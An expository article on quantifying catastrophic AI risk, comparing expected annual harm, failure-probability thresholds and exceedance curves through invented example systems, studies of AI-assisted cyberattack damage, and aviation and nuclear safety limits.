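# Expected harm, failure thresholds and exceedance curves as measures of catastrophic AI risk

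## What a figure for catastrophic risk is made of

Researchers call a risk from artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophic when an AI system might do harm on a very large scale through misuse, accident or loss of human control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives as examples several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Engineers have been estimating the risk of rare disasters for decades. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975, broke reactor failure down into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined them into an overall estimate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe it as the first large-scale use of these techniques on a complex engineered system. Governments now want similar estimates for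 AI. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate their "systemic risk" with state-of-the-art methods, although Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods those are.

Anyone estimating catastrophic risk has to decide what the number should measure before choosing a method. Two AI systems could each kill an average of 100 people a year in very different ways. One causes an accident about once a year, and each accident kills about 100 people. The other almost never kills anyone but could kill a billion in a very unlucky year. Operators of the first system can learn from its record of accidents, while the second would very probably have a clean record until the day of the disaster.

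### Risk as a set of triplets

The word "risk" has itself been hard to define. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define it. After four years the committee gave up and advised each author to define risk in his own way and explain that definition clearly.

Kaplan had by then already offered a definition with his colleague B. John Garrick, and many analysts still start from it. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer is a triplet $(s, p, x)$, in which $s$ describes a scenario, $p$ is its probability and $x$ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets, one for every scenario:

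$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk by the same three questions in its glossary entry *Probabilistic risk analysis*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI, where the scenarios are events that AI causes or makes worse.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They thought the usual phrase, probability times consequence, was misleading because multiplication can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent mishap, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They also thought a single number was too small a concept for risk, and that even a curve was not quite enough. Kaplan said in a later talk that risk is not a number, a curve or a vector, because none of these is in general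 big enough.

Still, somebody who must choose between two designs needs a way to rank them, and two lists of triplets have no natural order unless one is better on every count. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can reduce a risk to one number to make designs comparable, but they warn that this loses a great deal of information. Every measure of risk loses some, because it compresses the set of triplets. For example, Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a chosen period, which is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page from the Dutch university TU Delft, points out a limitation familiar to engineers, that an expected value does not show whether many small scenarios or a few enormous ones make up the risk.

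### Three invented systems

Three imaginary AI systems make the loss easy to see. They are invented for the purpose, and their numbers describe no real product.

- System A has on average one event a year, and each event kills 100 people.
- System B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1 million people.
- System C has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of an event that kills 1 billion people, roughly an eighth of everyone alive.

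Likelihood multiplied by deaths is 100 deaths a year in each case: 1 × 100 for A, 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 for B, and 1/10,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 for C. By Banerjee and Raju's definition, with deaths as the measure of harm and a year as the period, all three have the same risk. As sets of triplets they differ, because each set has a single triplet with its own scenario, likelihood and number of deaths.

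### Frequency, probability and time

The likelihood in a triplet can be either a frequency or a probability, which ordinary speech often conflates. Kaplan and Garrick use *frequency* for the outcome of repeated trials, such as how many times a year a certain pump fails. A frequency is a fact about the world, at least in principle, even if the trials take place only in a thought experiment. They use *probability* for a degree of confidence, and define its scale with an imaginary basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. You can use the same scale for things that happen only once, such as Kaplan's example of a mission to Mars. A catastrophe caused by AI is more like the Mars mission than the pump failures, although analysts commonly express its likelihood as a yearly rate.

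Unlike a probability, a frequency can exceed one. System A has a frequency of one event a year, but this does not make an event certain in any given year. If events arrive independently and at a steady rate, the probability of at least one in a year is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63 per cent, because some years have two or more events and others have none. For rare events, the frequency and the probability are nearly equal. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of at least one event in the year is also almost exactly 1 in 10,000, so people use the words interchangeably without causing problems.

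Either number needs a unit of exposure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation rules that measure risk per flight-hour and British nuclear rules that measure it per plant-year. The choice is less settled for AI, where risk could be measured per year, per model or per request. A tiny probability per request may add up to a large one over a year if the system answers a billion requests in that time.

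A yearly probability also looks smaller than it is to anyone who has to live with the system for a long time. Call the yearly probability $p$. The chance of getting through one year without an event is $1 - p$. If $p$ stays the same and the years are independent of one another, the chance of getting through $T$ years is $(1-p)^T$, and so the probability of at least one event in $T$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

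When $p \times T$ is small, this is very close to $p \times T$. For example, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. When $p \times T$ is larger, multiplying gives too high a figure. A yearly probability of 1 per cent gives 63 per cent over a century, but multiplying would give 100 per cent. The results for the invented systems are as follows.

| | System A | System B | System C |
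|---|---|---|---|
| Events expected per year | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths per event | 100 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Average deaths per year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one event in 1 year | 63% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance in 10 years | over 99.99% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| Chance in 100 years | practically certain | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |

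After ten years, System A will have killed about 1,000 people, while B and C will almost certainly have killed nobody. An inspector with only the accident record could not tell B from C, or either of them from a perfectly safe system.

Both of the formula's assumptions are doubtful for AI. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI model that detects phishing (fraudulent messages designed to steal passwords). Attackers learn from their failures and design later attempts accordingly, so a calculation that treats each attack as an independent and identical trial underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. Assuming a constant rate can also underestimate the risk when the system itself changes. If the yearly probability for System B began at 1 in 10,000 and doubled every year as its makers gave it new abilities, the probability of an event over ten years would be about 9.9 per cent,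 roughly a hundred times what the constant rate gives.

### Severity and its units

*Severity* is the size of the harm if an event happens. The three systems use deaths, which are easy to count and add. Money is the other common unit, and engineers who measure damage in euros get an average loss in euros per year. Koessler and colleagues also list looser scales: ranges such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, words such as "severe", or the occurrence of a dangerous event, such as somebody acquiring a biological weapon. A scale of events doesn't specify how much harm follows, so the triplet is still incomplete.

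Severity scores based on word scales can't be compared directly with figures such as deaths per year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that used a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with each level defined across several kinds of harm. Such a scale is a sensible way to get many people to rank many risks, but a catastrophe is not five times as bad as a negligible harm, and an average of the scores has no unit.

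Most disasters do several kinds of damage at once. Kaplan and Garrick allow for this by letting $x$ be a list of numbers instead of a single number. They reproduce a table for trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, in which each entry is the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. Anyone who wants a single scale must decide how many injuries, or how much money, count as much as one death, which is a moral judgement that data cannot settle. The point on the scale at which harm becomes "catastrophic" is also a choice. If the threshold is several million deaths, an event at System C qualifies easily and an event at System B falls a little short. AI statutes set their own definitions.

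### Chance and ignorance

The figures for A, B and C are true by assumption. Real figures come from people who do not know the true frequency, so they also carry *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from not knowing the right model or parameter rather than from chance variation in outcomes. A gambler who knows his die is fair faces only chance variation. If he suspects the die is loaded, he also faces epistemic uncertainty, which he can reduce by rolling the die a few hundred times.

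The distinction matters even when the numbers agree. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of a disaster next year at 1 in 10,000. Anna is sure that this is the system's true yearly probability. Ben is 99 per cent sure that the system is harmless, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has a 1 in 100 probability of disaster every year, and 1 per cent of 1 in 100 is 1 in 10,000. Over a century, Anna's figure grows to 1 per cent and Ben's to only 0.63 per cent, because he thinks the system is probably harmless however long it runs. If the century passes without a disaster, Anna has no reason to change her yearly figure. Ben should lower his for the following year to about 1 in 27,000, according to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

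Kaplan and Garrick's remedy is a fuller definition of risk that includes both kinds of uncertainty. For each scenario, the analyst gives a probability distribution over its possible frequencies instead of a single likelihood. The analyst can then say, for example, that they are 90 per cent confident that harm of a given size occurs no more often than once in 1,000 years.

The spread should be wide for AI. Touzet and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. They attribute it to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' limited access to the models, and the way developers make them, using an optimisation process that fits billions of internal numbers to data and leaves even the developers without a full blueprint of the result. Jackson and colleagues add that experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the values to put into them, whereas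 Ben knew which two possibilities to weigh.

### Marginal risk

A figure may describe all the harm of a certain kind or only the part that AI adds. The added part is the *marginal risk*, and it depends on a stated baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to find it. The analyst first estimates each step of a scenario as it would go without large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with the help of historical rates and past cases. The second estimate includes the models, and the marginal risk is the difference. If attacks that kill a million people had a frequency of 2 in 10,000 a year without AI and 3 in 10,000 with it, the marginal risk would be 1 in 10,000, exactly the figure for System B, though the public would face three times that. The method fits loss of control less well, for without the AI there is nothing to lose control of,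 and so no baseline. (For A, B and C the question does not arise: all their deaths are deaths that the system adds.)

A figure is also easiest to distort through the choice of baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that AI developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs while each step looks harmless. If each new model raises the frequency of disaster by 10 per cent over its predecessor, ten models raise it to 2.6 times the original level, although no developer has had to report an increase of more than 10 per cent.

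### Three measures

Analysts summarize a set of triplets in three main ways. *Expected annual harm* is the expected number of events per year times the average harm per event, summed over all scenarios. A *failure threshold* is a limit on the probability, per year or per unit of use, of an event at or above a stated severity. An *exceedance curve* gives, for each severity, the expected number of events per year that cause at least that much harm. When the harm is deaths, it is called an F-N curve. Some regulators draw a criterion line on this curve and judge risks above the line unacceptable.

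All of these can arguably be called risk. A guide to risk analysis from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, says risk can be the probability of failure in a given time or the whole distribution of outcomes. But each measure leaves out different information. The sum leaves out the sizes of the separate events. A limit on events that kill 1,000 people or more treats B and C differently only because C's event is rarer, and does not reflect that it is a thousand times larger. The curve includes sizes and frequencies but not scenarios, so an engineered pandemic and a power grid failure with the same death toll appear at the same point on the axis.

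A, B and C have the same expected annual harm, but people disagree about what to make of this. Someone who thinks a death counts the same whether it comes alone or with a billion others may think the measure is right to rate them equally. Someone else will object that one of the three could kill an eighth of humanity and that a decent measure should show this. Does averaging over scenarios hide the *tail*, the rare and most severe outcomes in a distribution of harm? If it does, would a threshold or a curve show it?

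## Expected annual harm

To calculate expected annual harm, an analyst needs an estimate for each scenario in the sum. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a common version of the formula for cases where people misuse AI to attack others. They call each kind of attack a pathway, and for pathway $j$ they multiply three numbers:

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

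Here $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_j$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ is the average harm from a success. The marginal risk from AI is then the difference from the baseline, summed over the pathways:

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_j^{AI} P_j^{AI} h_j^{AI} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

Suppose that fraudsters without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, that 2 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year. With AI they make 1,500 attempts, 3 per cent succeed, and each success costs $60,000. The expected harm is now $2.7 million, so AI adds $1.7 million. The harm nearly tripled, although no single factor rose by more than half, because the factors are multiplied together.

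### How far a year can stray from the average

The formula gives an average over many imaginary years. Real years vary around it, and insurers have long used a model called the compound Poisson process to work out by how much. In this model, events arrive independently at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per year, and each one causes an amount of harm $X$ drawn from the same distribution. The total harm in a year, $S$, then has

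$$E[S] = \lambda E[X], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(S) = \lambda E[X^2]$$

The variance has two sources. Events differ in size, which contributes $\lambda \mathrm{Var}(X)$, and some years have more events than others, which contributes $\lambda (E[X])^2$. Together they make $\lambda E[X^2]$. The mean therefore depends on the severity of events and the variance on the *square* of the severity, so rare but enormous events have a much greater effect on the variance. For the three invented systems, where all events at a given system are the same size, the results are:

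| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per year ($\lambda$) | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths per event | 100 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Mean deaths per year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Variance | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Standard deviation | 100 | 10,000 | about 316,000 |

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the usual measure of spread. For System A it is a fair guide to how much one year differs from the next. For System C it is about 316,000 deaths. That reflects how widely the outcomes are spread, but no year has a death toll near it, because almost every year has no deaths and one in 10 million has a billion.

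The spread also determines how long you would have to watch a system to learn its average. After $T$ years, the typical error in the observed average is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Reducing this error to 10 deaths, a tenth of the true figure, takes 100 years for A, a million years for B and a billion years for C, which in each case is long enough for about 100 events. Nobody can measure the expected harm of a system like B or C by keeping records, so any estimate has to come from a model of how the disaster would happen.

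### Building an estimate in six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, has published a general method for building such models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides the work into six steps, and the method's developers have tested it most thoroughly on cyberattacks.

The researchers first choose scenarios. They classify attacks by actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Published lists of each give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the researchers keep those that are plausible, have happened often, or would benefit most from AI. They then break each scenario into quantities an expert can estimate: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of getting through each stage of the attack, and the damage if the attack succeeds. An attacker must usually get through every stage, so the probabilities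 multiply. Five stages with a 60 per cent chance each give an overall chance of about 8 per cent.

Analysts have to judge how finely to divide an attack. Small pieces are easier to estimate and show where the attacker is most likely to fail. But experts may each imagine a different mechanism for the same piece, and their combined estimates may then describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

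In the third step, the researchers estimate the baseline without AI and ask an expert in the field to review it. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario about ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He disputed all three, which is encouraging, but the researchers had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. Two of his objections were rather mild. For example, the researchers had raised one probability from 50 to 85 per cent, and he called it "probably a little high".

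The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. These are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score models. A useful benchmark has to be relevant to the attack, accepted by other researchers and hard enough that the best models still fail much of it.

The fifth step connects benchmark scores to real attacks. The researchers pick a benchmark task and ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The experts then estimate how likely criminals with that model would be to get through a given stage of the attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty shows how the estimated probability rises with the model's ability. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then answer again. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their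 confidence that the true value lies within that range. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also experiment with using AI models in place of the experts.

The last step combines the experts' answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every quantity from a distribution fitted to an expert's range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of expected annual harm. An analyst can then make claims such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

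The 90 per cent in such a claim is confidence about an *average*, not the chance that damage will exceed $1 billion next year. The randomness in the simulation represents only epistemic uncertainty, the experts' doubt about the right values, rather than year-to-year luck. If an analyst knew the figures for Systems A and C exactly, every run for either system would return 100 deaths a year, and the two outputs would be identical spikes. The SaferAI researchers mention that simulating the luck of individual years inside each run would fix this, but they left it out to keep the first version simple.

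They also leave out any link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they expect more people to attack when attacks are more likely to work. This omission makes the estimate too low. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, criminals make 1,000 attempts and 10 per cent succeed, and in the other they make 3,000 and 30 per cent succeed. The average number of successes is 500, but multiplying the average number of attempts (2,000) by the average success rate (20 per cent) gives only 400.

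### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and measured harm in dollars. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted, enough for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. That scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, they used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

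Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best AI models as of October 2025 solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of the BountyBench tasks. With models at that level, expected annual harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. It was higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task. The increase came from both more attacks and better ones, and no single factor accounted for most of it across the scenarios. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

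In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm *fell* when attackers had AI. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But the researchers found a second reason in the shape of the estimates. They convert each range for a quantity such as damage into a mean with the formula

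$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $m$ is the best guess and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest values the quantity can take, fitted to the expert's range. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetric ones. To see what this does, take a best guess of $2 million with limits of $1 million and $30 million. The mean is $6.5 million. If the upper limit drops to $3 million, the mean drops to $2 million, although the best guess hasn't moved. Some of the apparent fall in risk may therefore have come from cutting off the high end of a range.

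The nine human experts and the simulated ones can be compared directly on the one scenario that both estimated. They mostly agreed on probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6 per cent. On quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, in places more than ten times larger. It was also more skewed, with a few very high possibilities pulling the mean above the middle half of the distribution. The extreme values in the human estimates grew more extreme as the imagined AI became more capable, while the simulated estimates had no such pattern. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but eight of the nine results are based on the simulated experts, who gave less weight to extreme outcomes.

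Even the human estimates may give the tail too little weight. An average includes every possible event, however rare, but the experts give a range for the average harm, not for the harm of individual attacks, and it is hard to judge intuitively how much a disaster that has never happened adds to an average. For example, 10,000 successful attacks a year that cost $100,000 each would cause $1 billion in annual harm. If one successful attack in 10 million instead cost $1 trillion, such a catastrophe would happen on average once in 1,000 years, but it would add another $1 billion to the expected annual harm. An expert with perfect records of the last 30 years would very probably have seen only the ordinary attacks, and would estimate the average at half its true value.

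*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its three-point estimates probably understate the total risk when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. It recommends modelling the tail separately. Murray and colleagues add that damage per attack is especially likely to have such a tail. Their figures should therefore be taken mainly as estimates of the harm from familiar kinds of attack.

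### A dollar figure for one AI model

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues went further and put a figure on a particular level of AI ability. AI companies use different and often incomparable terms to describe the dangerous abilities that would trigger extra safeguards. The researchers wanted to translate these descriptions into a common unit, which for cyberattacks was dollars of expected harm a year.

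Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. It includes the cost of defence but excludes theft of intellectual property and damage to reputations. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

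They divided the $500 billion among ten pathways and estimated what would happen if a public online service gave anyone access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 out of 10 attempts, so they set the success rate for serious break-ins at larger companies to 60 per cent. They rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models now solve about 93 per cent of it.

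Phishing is an example of the calculation. The baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. The researchers assume that AI adds 20 per cent more attempts and that 12 per cent of these succeed, which adds 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. Their assumptions for all ten pathways give the following results.

| Pathway | Added successes per year | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
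|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 1.92 million | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 360,000 | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 60,000 | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 15,000 | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, larger companies | 3,000 | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, larger companies | 1,500 | $4 million | $6 billion |
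| Attacks through unknown software flaws | 1.25 | $50 million | $63 million |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 0.35 | $500 million | $175 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 0.0024 | $3 billion | $7 million |
| National-scale compromise | 0.00024 | $10 billion | $2 million |

The total is $67.9 billion a year. The first four rows, which cover frequent and fairly unsophisticated crime, make up $49.65 billion, or 73 per cent of it. The researchers chose the baseline numbers to add up to $500 billion and say that the dominance of low-level crime is a modelling choice, so that share is not a finding about AI.

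The total also depends on two other assumptions. The calculation covers only added attempts and assumes that people already sending phishing messages get no help from AI. If their success rate also rose to 12 per cent, phishing would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The calculation also sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, although the same abilities help companies find and repair weaknesses. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if better defences cancelled half of the harm in the first four rows, and to $18.25 billion if they cancelled all of it.

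The 60 per cent success rate is also in doubt. Multiplying estimates for the separate stages of a break-in gives 8.4 per cent, and the researchers don't resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower figure would cut the expected harm through the two pathways for larger companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. But most of the total doesn't depend on the simulated attack. A model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion by the same method, because the assumptions about common crime would stay the same. So the headline figure is a poor guide to how dangerous the newly measured ability is. The researchers instead base their proposed trigger for extra safeguards on whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all, and they say this trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

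All the parameters are single values that the researchers chose to illustrate the method. They haven't yet run the Monte Carlo simulation that SaferAI's method calls for, so the $67.9 billion estimate has no proper uncertainty interval. Varying only the baseline from $100 billion to $1 trillion moves the result from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

### Yearly totals and single incidents

Anterola and colleagues compare their total with a reference figure of $1 billion. Even the lowest value in that range is more than 13 times as high, so they conclude that the harm from public access to such a model exceeds the reference whatever the true baseline. But the $1 billion comes from SB 53, a California law that applies it to damage from a *single incident*. They point out this mismatch and say they use the figure only to indicate an order of magnitude.

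The two quantities can differ greatly. A million $10,000 thefts a year cost $10 billion, although each theft is far below the legal limit. A disaster costing $100 billion, 100 times the legal limit, has an expected cost of only $100 million a year if its yearly probability is 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the reference figure.

The researchers' assumptions can be used to estimate how often AI would cause an incident of the size the law covers. If every successful attack costs exactly the average for its pathway, only the last two rows of the table contain incidents above $1 billion. Together they add 0.00264 incidents a year, or about one every 380 years. The annual total can therefore be 68 times the reference figure even though the chance that AI adds a billion-dollar incident in a given year is below 0.3 per cent. That chance would be higher if damage varied within a pathway, because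 some attacks through software suppliers would then cost more than $1 billion. The researchers deliberately kept the figures for the most sophisticated attacks small because they did not expect a model at this level to help elite attackers much.

By the compound Poisson formula, the last four of the ten rows contribute less than 0.4 per cent of the expected harm but about 63 per cent of the variance. An analyst who used the average to decide where to look more closely would concentrate on phishing and might drop the last two rows as negligible, even though they are the only rows in which one event does billions of dollars of damage.

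### Why there is no figure for biology

The same researchers tried to apply the formula to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties, but did not arrive at a number. For cybercrime, police reports, surveys and simulated attacks give some evidence about all three factors. For sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate the factors, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

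In a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, teams with access to the AI models of the time did not produce significantly more viable attack plans than teams with only the internet. In later trials by Anthropic, access to its models nearly doubled participants' scores on written laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. They also note the lack of a study that covers every stage of an attack, estimates the stages separately, compares them with a baseline and is accepted by several companies.

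They argue that large gains in the planning stages may make little difference while the physical work remains difficult, because an attacker has to succeed at every stage. The absolute probability of success does stay low, but expected harm also depends on how much damage a success would do. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and the remaining stages have a combined chance of 1 in 5,000. The overall chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, so an attempt will still almost certainly fail. But with one attempt a year and a million deaths from a success, expected harm rises by 100 deaths a year, which is equal to the expected harm from System B.

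The missing figure for biology affects any total of the risks of AI. Including cybercrime in the total but leaving biology blank amounts to assuming that the expected harm from biology is zero, and nobody has defended that value.

### What the average is good for

Expected annual harm remains popular because it is easier to combine across pathways than other measures. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so analysts can estimate each pathway separately and add the results, even if the pathways influence one another. They still have to avoid counting the same damage twice. Anterola and colleagues note, for example, that criminals use stolen passwords to launch ransomware attacks, so password theft and ransomware overlap. The spread of annual harm is harder to combine. If a flaw in widely used software lets thousands of attacks succeed in the same week, the average may stay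 the same while the worst years become much worse than the compound Poisson formula implies.

A common unit also lets people compare different risks and weigh safeguards against their cost. Anterola and colleagues estimate that safety filters on the public service would reduce the added harm from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion a year, while releasing the model for anyone to download and modify would double it. A filter that cost $1 billion a year would clearly be worth the money if these figures were reliable, but they are not yet, because the researchers had no measurements of how well such controls work and chose the values themselves. The calculation does show what would need to be measured. An analyst can also compare lives with dollars by using the value that governments place on preventing one death, although this adds a disputed number to the calculation.

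Estimates of frequent harms can also be tested. The SaferAI researchers point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, something is wrong with the model. This test would work well for phishing, but not for disasters as rare as System B's.

The main drawback of the measure is that it loses information, as Kaplan and Garrick warned. A safeguard that halves the frequency of events saves an average of 50 lives a year at System A, B or C, so a regulator who looked only at the average would pay the same for it in each case. Anyone who wants to know how likely a million deaths are needs another number. Murray and colleagues recognise this and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

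## Limits on the probability of failure

A failure threshold is a limit on the kind of probability that Murray and colleagues suggest decision-makers may want. It specifies the event that counts as failure, a unit of exposure such as a year or an hour of flight, and a maximum probability. For example, a rule might require that an AI system have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. A number alone, such as "one in a billion", does not set a standard of safety without the event and the unit.

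### One in a billion per flight hour

That figure comes from aviation. US rules require any "catastrophic failure condition" in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains both terms. A catastrophic condition kills several people and normally destroys the aircraft. It is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen during the combined operational lives of all aircraft of that type, which means a probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. Less severe failures have higher probability limits.

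| Class of failure | Typical effect on passengers | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths | about 1 in a billion |

British regulators worked out the limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of them. System faults in a new design should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft together. To avoid this, the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure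 conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gave each a limit of 1 in a billion. European regulators admit in *AMJ25.1309 Change15* that they chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for a single failure condition is a hundredth of the total allowed for all such conditions. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year each over 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, so engineers would be right not to expect to see it. A hundred such conditions would together cause nine accidents on average.

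The FAA doesn't accept a low calculated probability alone as proof of safety. Except in very unusual circumstances, it doesn't allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability below 1 in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them and the single-failure rules have proved acceptably safe. That record supports keeping those figures in aviation, but it gives other industries little reason to adopt them without the rest of aviation's safety system.

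### One in a million per year

Britain's nuclear regulator instead limits the risk to an individual. Koessler and colleagues report that it considers a member of the public's risk of death from a plant "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

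The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has no formula for deciding when a cost is "grossly" disproportionate. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), its inspectors start from a factor of 10 for high risks, which was suggested in evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. On that basis, an operator would have to install a safeguard that prevents £1 million of expected harm unless it cost more than about £10 million. The Health and Safety Executive (1988) published the British guidelines on tolerable risk because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the same inquiry, had recommended it in 1986.

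Some of the limits are also less strict than they appear. *The new safety assessment principles*, an article by the consultancy Risktec, describes how nuclear inspectors renamed their "basic safety limits" to "basic safety levels", which an operator may exceed with an extremely robust argument that reducing the risk further is not reasonably practicable.

Koessler and colleagues find three ways regulators justify such figures. Some look at risks people already accept, such as driving. Others compare their industry with others that have similar benefits, as US nuclear regulators did with coal power. A few, mainly in shipping, weigh costs against benefits systematically. But most regulators seem to have copied a number used elsewhere, which may be why 1 in a million a year appears in so many industries.

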